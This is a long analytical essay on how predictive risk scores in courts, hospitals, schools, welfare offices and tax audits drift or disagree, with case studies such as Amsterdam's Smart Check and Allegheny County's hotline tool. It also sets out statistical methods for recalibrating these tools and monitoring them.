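Sampson, one of the researchers on the Chicago study, writes in Vital City that New York City's pretrial instruments were unchanged for nearly two decades. In 2017 the city's Criminal Justice Agency announced that it was building a replacement on data from 2009 to 2015, which were already out of date. Supervised release had become citywide in March 2016, after pilots in some areas, so, as Koepke and Robinson point out, the data could show almost nothing about the effect of the programme that judges would be using. The data also covered years of policing practices that a court had ruled unconstitutional.

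The Chicago study didn't test New York's old tool, and the tool's age alone doesn't prove that it was wrong. Someone would have to compare its scores with the city's missed hearings year by year to know how far the scores had drifted.

### Hospitals outside the original data

Hospitals learn many outcomes within days, so their tools are easier to check than a court's or a prison's. A model that predicts kidney injury, built on American veterans' records, is a useful case because 94% of the original patients were male. Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Model across Health Systems*, rebuilt the main parts of the model, trained it on veterans, and tested it on veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital.

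The model did worse for women in both places. Its risk estimates were poorly calibrated for the milder stages of kidney injury, and its AUC was lower for the more severe stages. Updating the model with data from the academic hospital, where the numbers of men and women were more balanced, largely removed the difference at that hospital, but the difference remained among veterans. A shortage of women in the training data therefore probably doesn't fully explain the problem, and a hospital can't assume that adding data from elsewhere will fix it. The study tested a reconstruction, so it shows how such a model might perform when moved to another hospital, not how a tool performed in daily use.

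The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

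The model was much less useful than its advertised AUC suggested, but much of the gap in AUC may come from Epic's original test rather than from a change in patients. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, and a model can easily identify a patient whom doctors are already treating. Epic also defined sepsis differently from Wong and colleagues.

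The pandemic gives a clearer example of shift in a tool already in use. In a second study, of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19 while the number of patients fell by 35%. The extra alerts weren't necessarily false, since many COVID patients were very ill. But Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They attribute these to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital noticed the fault within weeks because false alarms interrupt nurses, but inflated bail scores are harder to notice because they cause no such interruption.

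In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis onset, reduced its sepsis model's reliance on doctors' antibiotic orders, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before use.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Retraining a tool every year doesn't guarantee that its scores will be good or useful. Wisconsin's education department began using its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. Even so, the pupils whose data was used to train the 2020–21 model had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

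Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The ranking was therefore informative overall, although most pupils labelled high risk graduated on time.

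The predicted chances of graduating were far from the actual rates. For groups with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted chance was about 35% among white pupils and about 60% among non-white pupils. Perdomo and colleagues call the general miscalibration benign because schools use the ranking. But the error differed between the two groups, so a school working down the list would reach a white pupil before a non-white pupil with the same real risk.

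Shift seems unlikely to explain errors this large. If the state's graduation rate had risen from 85% to 90% since the training years, correcting for that base-rate shift would raise a score of 35% to only 46%. Successful help for pupils at risk could also make the scores look too pessimistic, but the study's estimates of that effect are much smaller than 45 points. A mistake in how the system produced its probabilities is more plausible, and an ordinary calibration check on held-out pupils might have caught it. The fall in AUC could reflect either shift or an overly favourable first estimate.

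The study also used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped pupils. The department added and subtracted a margin of about 3 points to give each score a range, and labelled a pupil high risk if the whole range lay below 78.5%. Pupils who scored just under 75.5% were therefore labelled high risk, while those just over it were labelled moderate risk. These pupils are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in graduation at that point should come from the label.

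Pupils just inside the high-risk category were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1). Both results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit and with no benefit. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), drawing on findings from before the paper's publication, reported that the system had no effect on pupils labelled high risk. That claim is stronger than the published result, which does not rule out zero effect but does not establish it either.

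One reason for the uncertainty is that the department collected no systematic data on the help pupils received, as Liu and colleagues note. An evaluator can therefore see that a pupil was flagged and later graduated, but not whether the pupil was tutored in between. Liu and colleagues also note that the department gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. Educators told The Markup that they had little training in how the predictions worked, and students described the high-risk label as stigmatising.

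Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about a pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as its size, spending and average test results. They used each model to list the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk of not graduating. The graduation rate was 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. If extra help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 11% of a year group of 65,000 would produce about 360 more graduates whichever list is used.

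That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for everyone on both lists. If it instead prevents one dropout in eight, helping the pupils on the individual list would prevent about 350 dropouts and helping those on the school-based list about 285, because the individual list contains more pupils who would otherwise drop out. School-based targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools. Still, the difference is modest, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. If Wisconsin had no effective help to offer, correcting the scores would have changed little for its pupils.

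### What the lawsuits and cancellations show

Surveys of failed systems cover far more cases than these follow-ups but rarely identify a statistical cause. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 American court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits. The study traces wrong decisions to flawed data, poor design choices and limits of the systems, which kept legal requirements from being translated properly into code. That description fits hand-written rules at least as well as trained models. The published summary gives no count of trained models and does not list shift or instability as a cause.

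An earlier survey, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), covers ten years of lawsuits over similar systems. It emphasises errors in design and execution, and agencies that adopted tools without adequate notice or oversight.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study for the foundation Carnegie UK, found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Only 31 of these had gone into use, so the total overstates how many tools failed in use. Another nine had reached a pilot or test, and three never got past investigation or development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use.

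The study includes any technical system that helps or replaces human decisions. Its totals don't separate trained models from coded rules, so they don't show how many of the systems are trained models that predict outcomes from past cases. Seventeen of the cases concern facial recognition, which relies on trained models but identifies faces instead of predicting what a person will do. Others involve predictive policing or risk scores for child welfare. Two of the most harmful systems, Australia's "robodebt" and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, matched records and wrongly accused thousands of people.

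Redden and colleagues counted the reasons for each cancellation, allowing more than one per system. Doubts within government about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. No category covers shift or disagreement between equally accurate models. A tool that had gone out of date would presumably be counted under effectiveness, along with tools that had never worked and tools that staff found useless. The number of cancellations in which either problem played a part is therefore unknown.

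### Why so few known cases are hard to interpret

Lawsuits and newspapers are good at finding errors that people can check against their own records, but poor at finding errors in risk scores. If an agency wrongly claims that a woman owes $3,000, she can compare the claim with her payslips. If a court puts her risk of missing a hearing at 40% when it is really 20%, and she attends every hearing, her attendance doesn't show that the score was wrong, because most people correctly scored at 40% also attend. Finding the error requires comparing many scores with many outcomes.

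Errors often stay hidden even when a person could in principle discover them. In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a dissertation based on interviews and court records, Gules-Guctas (2023) found that claimants struggled to learn whether an automated decision was wrong and what the error might be. Agencies gave poor explanations, and administrative hearings were of little use for questioning the system. Formal audits also missed some types of error that later emerged in court.

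Courts can stop a system without finding out why its predictions were wrong. In some of the cases that Redden and colleagues describe, judges ruled on grounds such as due process, privacy and human rights. A plaintiff who wins because the agency never explained its decision has no reason to pay a statistician to check whether the model was also out of date.

The number of known failures therefore depends on how many agencies check. Suppose 100 agencies use risk scores and 40 of the scores have become seriously wrong. If five agencies, chosen at random, compare their scores with outcomes and publish the results, we would expect to hear of two failures. We would also hear of two if all 100 agencies did the same and only two scores were wrong. We can't tell these situations apart from the surveys, because they don't record how many agencies checked and found nothing wrong.

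## Pilots and field studies inside agencies

Amsterdam did compare its scores with outcomes, and it let outsiders see the results. In 2023 the city tried a model called Smart Check on live welfare applications and stopped within months. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports audited the model and describes how in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals.

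### A model trained on suspicious cases

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes joint reporting by three newsrooms, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to open fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

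The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 received further checks.

Someone had already found a reason to investigate these 3,400 people, so they were not typical applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

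Officials had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

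The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. (The third row is the false positive rate.) An agency can calculate the false positive share by checking only the people it flagged, which is useful when nobody has examined the rest.

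### Two tests and a pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

The city responded by reweighting the training cases. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, it gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. Among people without that label, it did the reverse. Suppose 47 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. Weights of 1.14 for the 47 and 0.89 for the 60, with matching weights for everyone else, bring the investigation-worthy share to 53.5% in both groups. This weakens the association the model can learn between features common among non-Western applicants and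 the investigation-worthy label.

This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities on the earlier applications. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city therefore used it on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August 2023, while the government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *Researchworthiness*, gives them as April to July.

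| Who was screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The audit also found that full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, a gap the city hadn't looked for, and that reweighting by nationality widened it.

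Accounts of the pilot's overall performance conflict. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a check. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about how the model was tested against caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, and a change in applicants could bias the comparison toward either the model or the caseworkers.

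In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged some groups more than others.

### What a score of 0.56 meant

Smart Check probably overestimated applicants' risk because its training data contained so many problem cases. The base-rate correction described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.075, so the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a risk of roughly 9%. To flag only people with a real risk of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about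 0.94.

The 9% is only an illustration. It assumes that 7% of applications are worth investigating, but 7% is how often caseworkers flagged people, and the true share is unknown. Caseworkers flagged many people who had done nothing wrong and presumably missed others who had. A score of 0.56 would mean a risk of about 4% if the true share were 3%, and about 18% if it were 15%.

The correction also assumes that people without a problem look the same in both sets of records, but in the training data someone had suspected even these people. Their counterparts in the ordinary queue probably have tidier files, so fewer of them would reach 0.56 than the correction implies.

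Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but it would also have missed more applications with real problems. If the threshold was 0.56 throughout, it can't explain why the model wrongly flagged more men at one point and more women at another. Raising it might have narrowed or widened the gaps between groups, depending on how many people in each group scored just above the old cut-off.

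### Why the differences might have reversed

A fall in the base rate doesn't explain the reversal either, because it should have brought the old bias back. The figures for the first model imply that about 47% of Dutch people and 60% of non-Dutch people in that dataset were investigation-worthy. If reweighting had given both groups a false positive share of 15% on the same data, the false positive rate would have been 15/53 = 28% for Dutch people and 15/40 = 37% for non-Dutch people, since a smaller share of non-Dutch people had nothing to investigate. If only 7% of each group were investigation-worthy in the pilot and those rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would become 26% and 35%. The city would then have seen a gap against non-Dutch applicants, but it saw a gap against Dutch applicants.

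The applicants may have changed in some other way. The first test covered eleven months, some of them during the pandemic, while the pilot covered one summer. The reweighting was just strong enough to balance the groups in the older data. If the groups' files had become more alike by 2023, the same weights would have pushed the model too far towards flagging Dutch people. This seems to me the most natural explanation for the bias by nationality. It is less convincing for the bias by sex, which the city did not try to correct, although some features may be linked to both sex and nationality.

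Reviewers may also have changed their standards. Whether a flag counts as false depends on the employee who checks it, and during the pilot a decision to investigate had real consequences for the applicant. The model's wrong flags in the pilot also followed the same pattern as the caseworkers'. Both would appear to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often if reviewers were more willing to clear those groups. But the first test found the reverse, so this explanation holds only if the reviewers in that test judged differently. The city could check by giving both sets of reviewers the same files without saying when they were submitted.

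Chance is also a serious possible explanation for the gap between men and women. The published accounts give the 22% gap but not the number of men and women behind it. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the counts would be 160 and 195, and the probability would fall to about one in 30. The audit also compared groups in eight ways, including by age and parenthood. Even if the model treated every group equally, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level about a third of the time.

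The last possible explanation is underspecification. Unstable training can't by itself make a model reverse between March and June, because a trained model doesn't change. But many reweighted models might have balanced the groups on the 2021–22 applications and then behaved differently in the pilot. If so, the city happened to pick one that reversed. The city could test this by retraining and reweighting the model with several seeds, as in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, and running every copy on both sets of applications. The audit reports no such test, and the city couldn't reproduce its original split into training and test cases.

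The available results don't show which explanation is right. Groot Wassink could stop the pilot without knowing this, but anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know, because new weights would help if the applicants had changed but not if the reviewers were inconsistent.

### One application, two possible scores

Smart Check never rejected anyone by itself. According to the Algorithm Register, after the system flags an application, one employee checks whether it deserves investigation, another investigates, and a third makes the decision. Most agencies offer a similar reassurance, but it is meaningful only if the people involved decide differently when a score is unreliable.

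*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at a selective American university. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. The score came from one of two models that predicted whether the university would admit the applicant. The model was chosen at random for each application, and the officers did not know which one had been used.

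The two models used the same features and fitting method. One was trained on the 2020–21 applications and the other on those plus the previous year's. The second did slightly better on held-out 2020–21 applications, with an AUC of 0.878 compared with 0.869. But its older data might have suited the new year less well, so the university had no strong reason to prefer either model. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points.

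This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants, because researchers choose at random between two scores that the university might equally well have used.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33) could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which score officers saw.

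That conclusion is too reassuring for two reasons. First, the experiment rules out only effects larger than about 1 percentage point. When 4% of applicants get in, one extra point would raise their chances by a quarter, which would matter to them.

The second concerns applicants whose two scores were far apart. The paper lists the effect separately for each size of gap, and some of the signs appear to be wrong. For example, when the first model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. The paper records this effect as -3.7 percentage points, but by its own definition the effect is positive. The other rows for applicants whom the first model scored higher have the same problem, but the overall result doesn't. The following table combines gaps in both directions, using the paper's admission rates.

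| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

For gaps of two to six points combined, officers admitted about 4.2% of applicants with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 100. But choosing where to divide the table after seeing the results makes a striking difference easier to find, so this isn't proof that the scores swayed officers. The row for a gap of five also shows a large difference in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain if officers were following the scores. Still, the data don't support the claim that scores made no difference even when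 the models disagreed substantially. Lee and colleagues also report no effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model. That result averages over similar subgroups, so it needs the same check.

Even a true effect of zero could be explained in two ways, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Officers may have known that small differences in score mean little, or they may have paid the scores little attention. In the second case, arbitrary scores do no harm, but the model is also no use when its scores are accurate. Officers admitted more high-scoring applicants overall, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models used the same grades and essays that officers read.

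### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones, which the admissions experiment did not allow. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will be the subject of another call or will be placed outside the home. It gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the highest-risk child. If the placement score is 18 or more, a worker who wants to close the case without investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

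Some time after the launch, the county discovered that its live database queries were returning zeros for facts that were on file. The model therefore gave some families the wrong score, usually by a small amount. This was a shift in the features, because the model had learned from records without the false zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score workers had seen. Their data cover decisions on 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, before and after the tool's launch.

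The tool changed workers' decisions. Among calls that should have had the mandatory flag, workers sent 58% for investigation before the launch and 71% after it. They did not always follow the flag, however, and investigated only 66% of the calls that showed it.

The clearest evidence comes from calls whose displayed scores were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Workers were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have had a mandatory flag, whatever score they saw.

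De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as workers detecting and overriding mistakes. I think it shows something slightly weaker, because workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, and the false zeros affected the score but not those records. A worker who saw a serious history and hardly glanced at the score would produce the same pattern as one who noticed that the score was wrong. Families were better off either way, but only a worker who noticed the error would have helped the county find it.

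Scores that were too high are a harder test, because the worker has to leave a family alone against the tool's advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers investigated 57% of calls with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 66% of all calls with a flag. This difference is weak evidence that workers corrected the errors, because only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, according to a reanalysis of the county's data by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova in a later manuscript, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The margin of error around 57% is therefore about 15 percentage points either way, and the true rate could easily be 66%.

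In their reanalysis, Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a mistaken flag made the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker (p = 0.02, which missed their 1% significance threshold). Investigations that followed a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to lead to services. Workers may therefore have been better at catching cases the tool scored too low than at overriding mistaken flags, which required a supervisor's signature to dismiss. The researchers also found that the fault didn't affect families at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways they couldn't adjust for.

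### Why other officials might do worse

Hotline workers had advantages that officials elsewhere may lack. They had learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a call without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, but can't tell from their data. The workers also had the correct information in front of them. A court clerk who sees only a risk score and a list of charges has much less information for catching a mistake.

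The Allegheny staff could also see signs of the error, which is not true of most distribution shifts, because the false zeros contradicted facts in the county's own database. In the imaginary court, nothing in a defendant's file would show that the text messages had made the training data outdated. A judge would have to know about the change and guess how much it mattered, and her experience comes from the same outdated years as the training data. The Allegheny result is therefore good evidence about whether people catch faulty inputs, but weak evidence about whether they catch outdated relationships in the training data.

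The admissions experiment is limited in a similar way. It tests whether differences between two models' scores carry through to officers' decisions. If both models had been wrong about an applicant in the same direction, the experiment would have shown no effect, however closely officers followed the scores. The university also presented its score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off, whereas in Amsterdam a score of 0.57 instead of 0.55 sent an application to a different department.

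Evidence from courts is also mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on their decisions, and a Virginia study in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences. They also cite an experiment in which people supervising an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An unreliable score can affect outcomes more in Catalonia, where staff decisions reportedly almost always match the tool's result, than in Allegheny County, where workers declined to investigate a third of the calls with a mandatory flag.

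An agency can estimate how much arbitrary differences between models affect its staff's decisions by copying the design of the admissions experiment. It trains two models that it would be equally willing to use, shows staff one of the two scores at random, and compares decisions about people on whom the models disagree. The agency doesn't need data on what later happens to these people, so a court or employment office could have a result as soon as its staff had made enough decisions. In the admissions experiment, more than 14,000 disagreements were too few to rule out that the choice of score changed an applicant's chances by a quarter, partly because admission was rare. An agency that approves half its applicants could detect an effect of that relative size with fewer than 1,000 disagreements.

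## Remedies and how they performed when tested

Robust training is meant to prepare a model for a change that hasn't been specified in advance. In experiments by Gardner and colleagues, it didn't consistently beat ordinary training. The other remedies for distribution shift use information about what has changed, usually recent outcomes. Remedies for underspecification require different things, such as more models or a reason to prefer one of them.

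### Correcting the scores

The cheapest repair is recalibration, which keeps the model and changes only how its output converts to a percentage. An analyst takes recent cases with known outcomes and fits

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the old score

Changing only a multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Changing b as well moves the scores closer together or further apart.

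In the imaginary court, the text messages halved the risk in all three groups. The table shows what each version of recalibration would do with plenty of recent cases.

| Old score | True risk after the messages | Changing a only | Changing a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| 30% | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 57% | 42% |

Both versions end the needless check-ins for the middle group. The second also gets the top group nearly right, but it needs more cases because there is another number to estimate.

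Recalibration assumes that the model still ranks people correctly. The Chicago model didn't, because some of the weights had changed between generations. Recalibration also requires recent outcomes that reflect the situation the court wants to predict. If they come from people who had weekly check-ins, a low rate may only show that the check-ins worked.

An agency without recent outcomes can still correct for a base-rate shift. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's new base rate from its unlabelled cases, correcting the scores, and then setting a separate threshold for each group so that the tool flags the same share of each group.

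Asiaee and Aryan report that their method restored equal flagging across groups on synthetic and partly synthetic data, with little loss of accuracy. Tests on such data can show that the method works when its assumption holds, but an agency must still check whether it holds for its own clients. The agency may also not want equal flagging. If members of one group started missing fewer hearings, the court's tool would flag them less often than other groups, and one way to restore equal flagging would be to flag more of them.

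### Retraining and changed decisions

Retraining refits the whole model, so it can correct weights that recalibration does not change. Results can differ between places, as Cao and colleagues found when they updated their kidney-injury model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe regular retraining as a common strategy but urge caution where a model's output strongly influences its future training data, as in predictive policing.

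Retraining also changes decisions about people whose circumstances haven't changed. In the admissions study by Lee and colleagues, adding one year of training data changed most applicants' scores.

A small gain in accuracy can hide many changes in individual predictions. Suppose the court's old model is right about 7,500 of 10,000 defendants and the new one is right about 7,600. The new model may have corrected 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 1,100 and made 1,000 new ones. The court can tell which happened by running both models on the same past cases. In the second case, it should at least check that the 100 extra correct predictions aren't due to chance. If the models were equally good, the 2,100 cases on which they disagree would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 23. A split of 1,100 to 1,000 is 50 away from even, so the improvement is probably real,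 but about 1,000 people still get a worse prediction than before.

### Predicting what would happen without help

If a model predicts what would happen to people without help, the help that some people got in the past doesn't distort its predictions. But an agency can check those predictions only against people who didn't get help, and they may differ from the people who did.

When a programme has too few places, allocating them by lottery can show whom it helps. Suppose 400 job seekers qualify for 200 places on a course and the employment office draws lots. The outcomes of the 200 who miss out show what happens without the course, and comparing them with the outcomes of those who attend shows whom it helps. The office can then test its predictions on both groups. The lottery does not reduce the number of places, though some people miss out who would have got a place under another rule.

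Good predictions of this kind don't ensure better decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot, published in 2009, that randomised which caseworkers could use a tool that estimated which employment programme would help each job seeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so the pilot was a poor test of its recommendations.

### How many cases it takes to notice a change

An agency can learn from monitoring when a repair is necessary. Checks on incoming data take little effort and can start on the first day. A daily count of zeros in each column would probably have exposed the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

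*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes operational audits, which check data pipelines and logging, from functional audits, which test whether the system still performs as intended. A functional audit of a risk score needs outcomes, and the agency has to decide how many to wait for.

Suppose 10% of people with a certain score used to miss a hearing, and the court wants to notice if the rate rises to 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. If the old rate comes from a very large number of cases, the number of new cases required is approximately

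n = [1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.10)²

which comes to 316. The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. With 316 cases and a true rate of 10%, the court expects about 32 missed hearings, and chance will seldom produce more than 42. If the true rate is 15%, it expects about 47, and the count will exceed 42 about four times in five.

The number of cases needed to notice a change depends heavily on the size of the change. Noticing a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 1,860 cases. It takes more if the old rate is uncertain. A court with no older records that compares two equally long periods needs about 690 cases in each to notice a rise from 10% to 15%.

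Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. A court that tests 12 separate months at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. The court can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 12, but each monthly check then needs about 540 cases. A busy city court may have that many in a month, but a small county may not have them in a year. Checking each age or ethnic group separately requires the full number of cases in every group.

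A prison service that predicts reoffending over five years can't wait for complete outcomes, but it could compare the share of people who return within one year of release with the share in earlier years. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take a sample of 316 people. At Catalonia's 2019 rate of 1,881 releases a year, that many people leave prison in about two months, so the service could detect the rise about 14 months after the first of them was released. This works only if early returns change along with later ones.

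Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating all such monitoring as a statistical problem, in which an auditor estimates the risk that a system has broken a stated requirement. This suits agencies whose outcome data are late or incomplete, but someone still has to choose the requirement. In an example from their paper, one auditing tool supported both ProPublica's claim that COMPAS was unfair and the developer's claim that it was fair, because the two sides defined fairness differently.

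### Random audits by the US tax agency

Monitoring outcomes helps little if an agency sees them only for the people it selected. A tax office that audits only suspicious returns won't learn about a new kind of evasion in returns that don't look suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service has dealt with this by also auditing some returns at random.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that IRS auditors examined about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line, though the number had been falling. The IRS used the results to estimate how much tax went unpaid and to train a model that helped choose returns for ordinary audits. It didn't train the model on those ordinary audits, so the model's earlier choices didn't determine its training data.

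The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure unpaid tax. They took returns that the IRS had audited at random from 2006 to 2014 and treated them as the whole population. Each year, a selection method could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received the audit results a year later and then estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. Because every return had already been audited, the researchers could compare the estimate with the actual average, which an agency normally can't do.

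| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, plus some random audits | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |

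Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment. It selects more often from the high-risk bins but chooses at random within each bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, which the analyst can use to weight the results. A return with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 returns, and one with a 50% chance counts as two. The estimate is right on average, but one unusual return from a rarely chosen bin can change it a lot.

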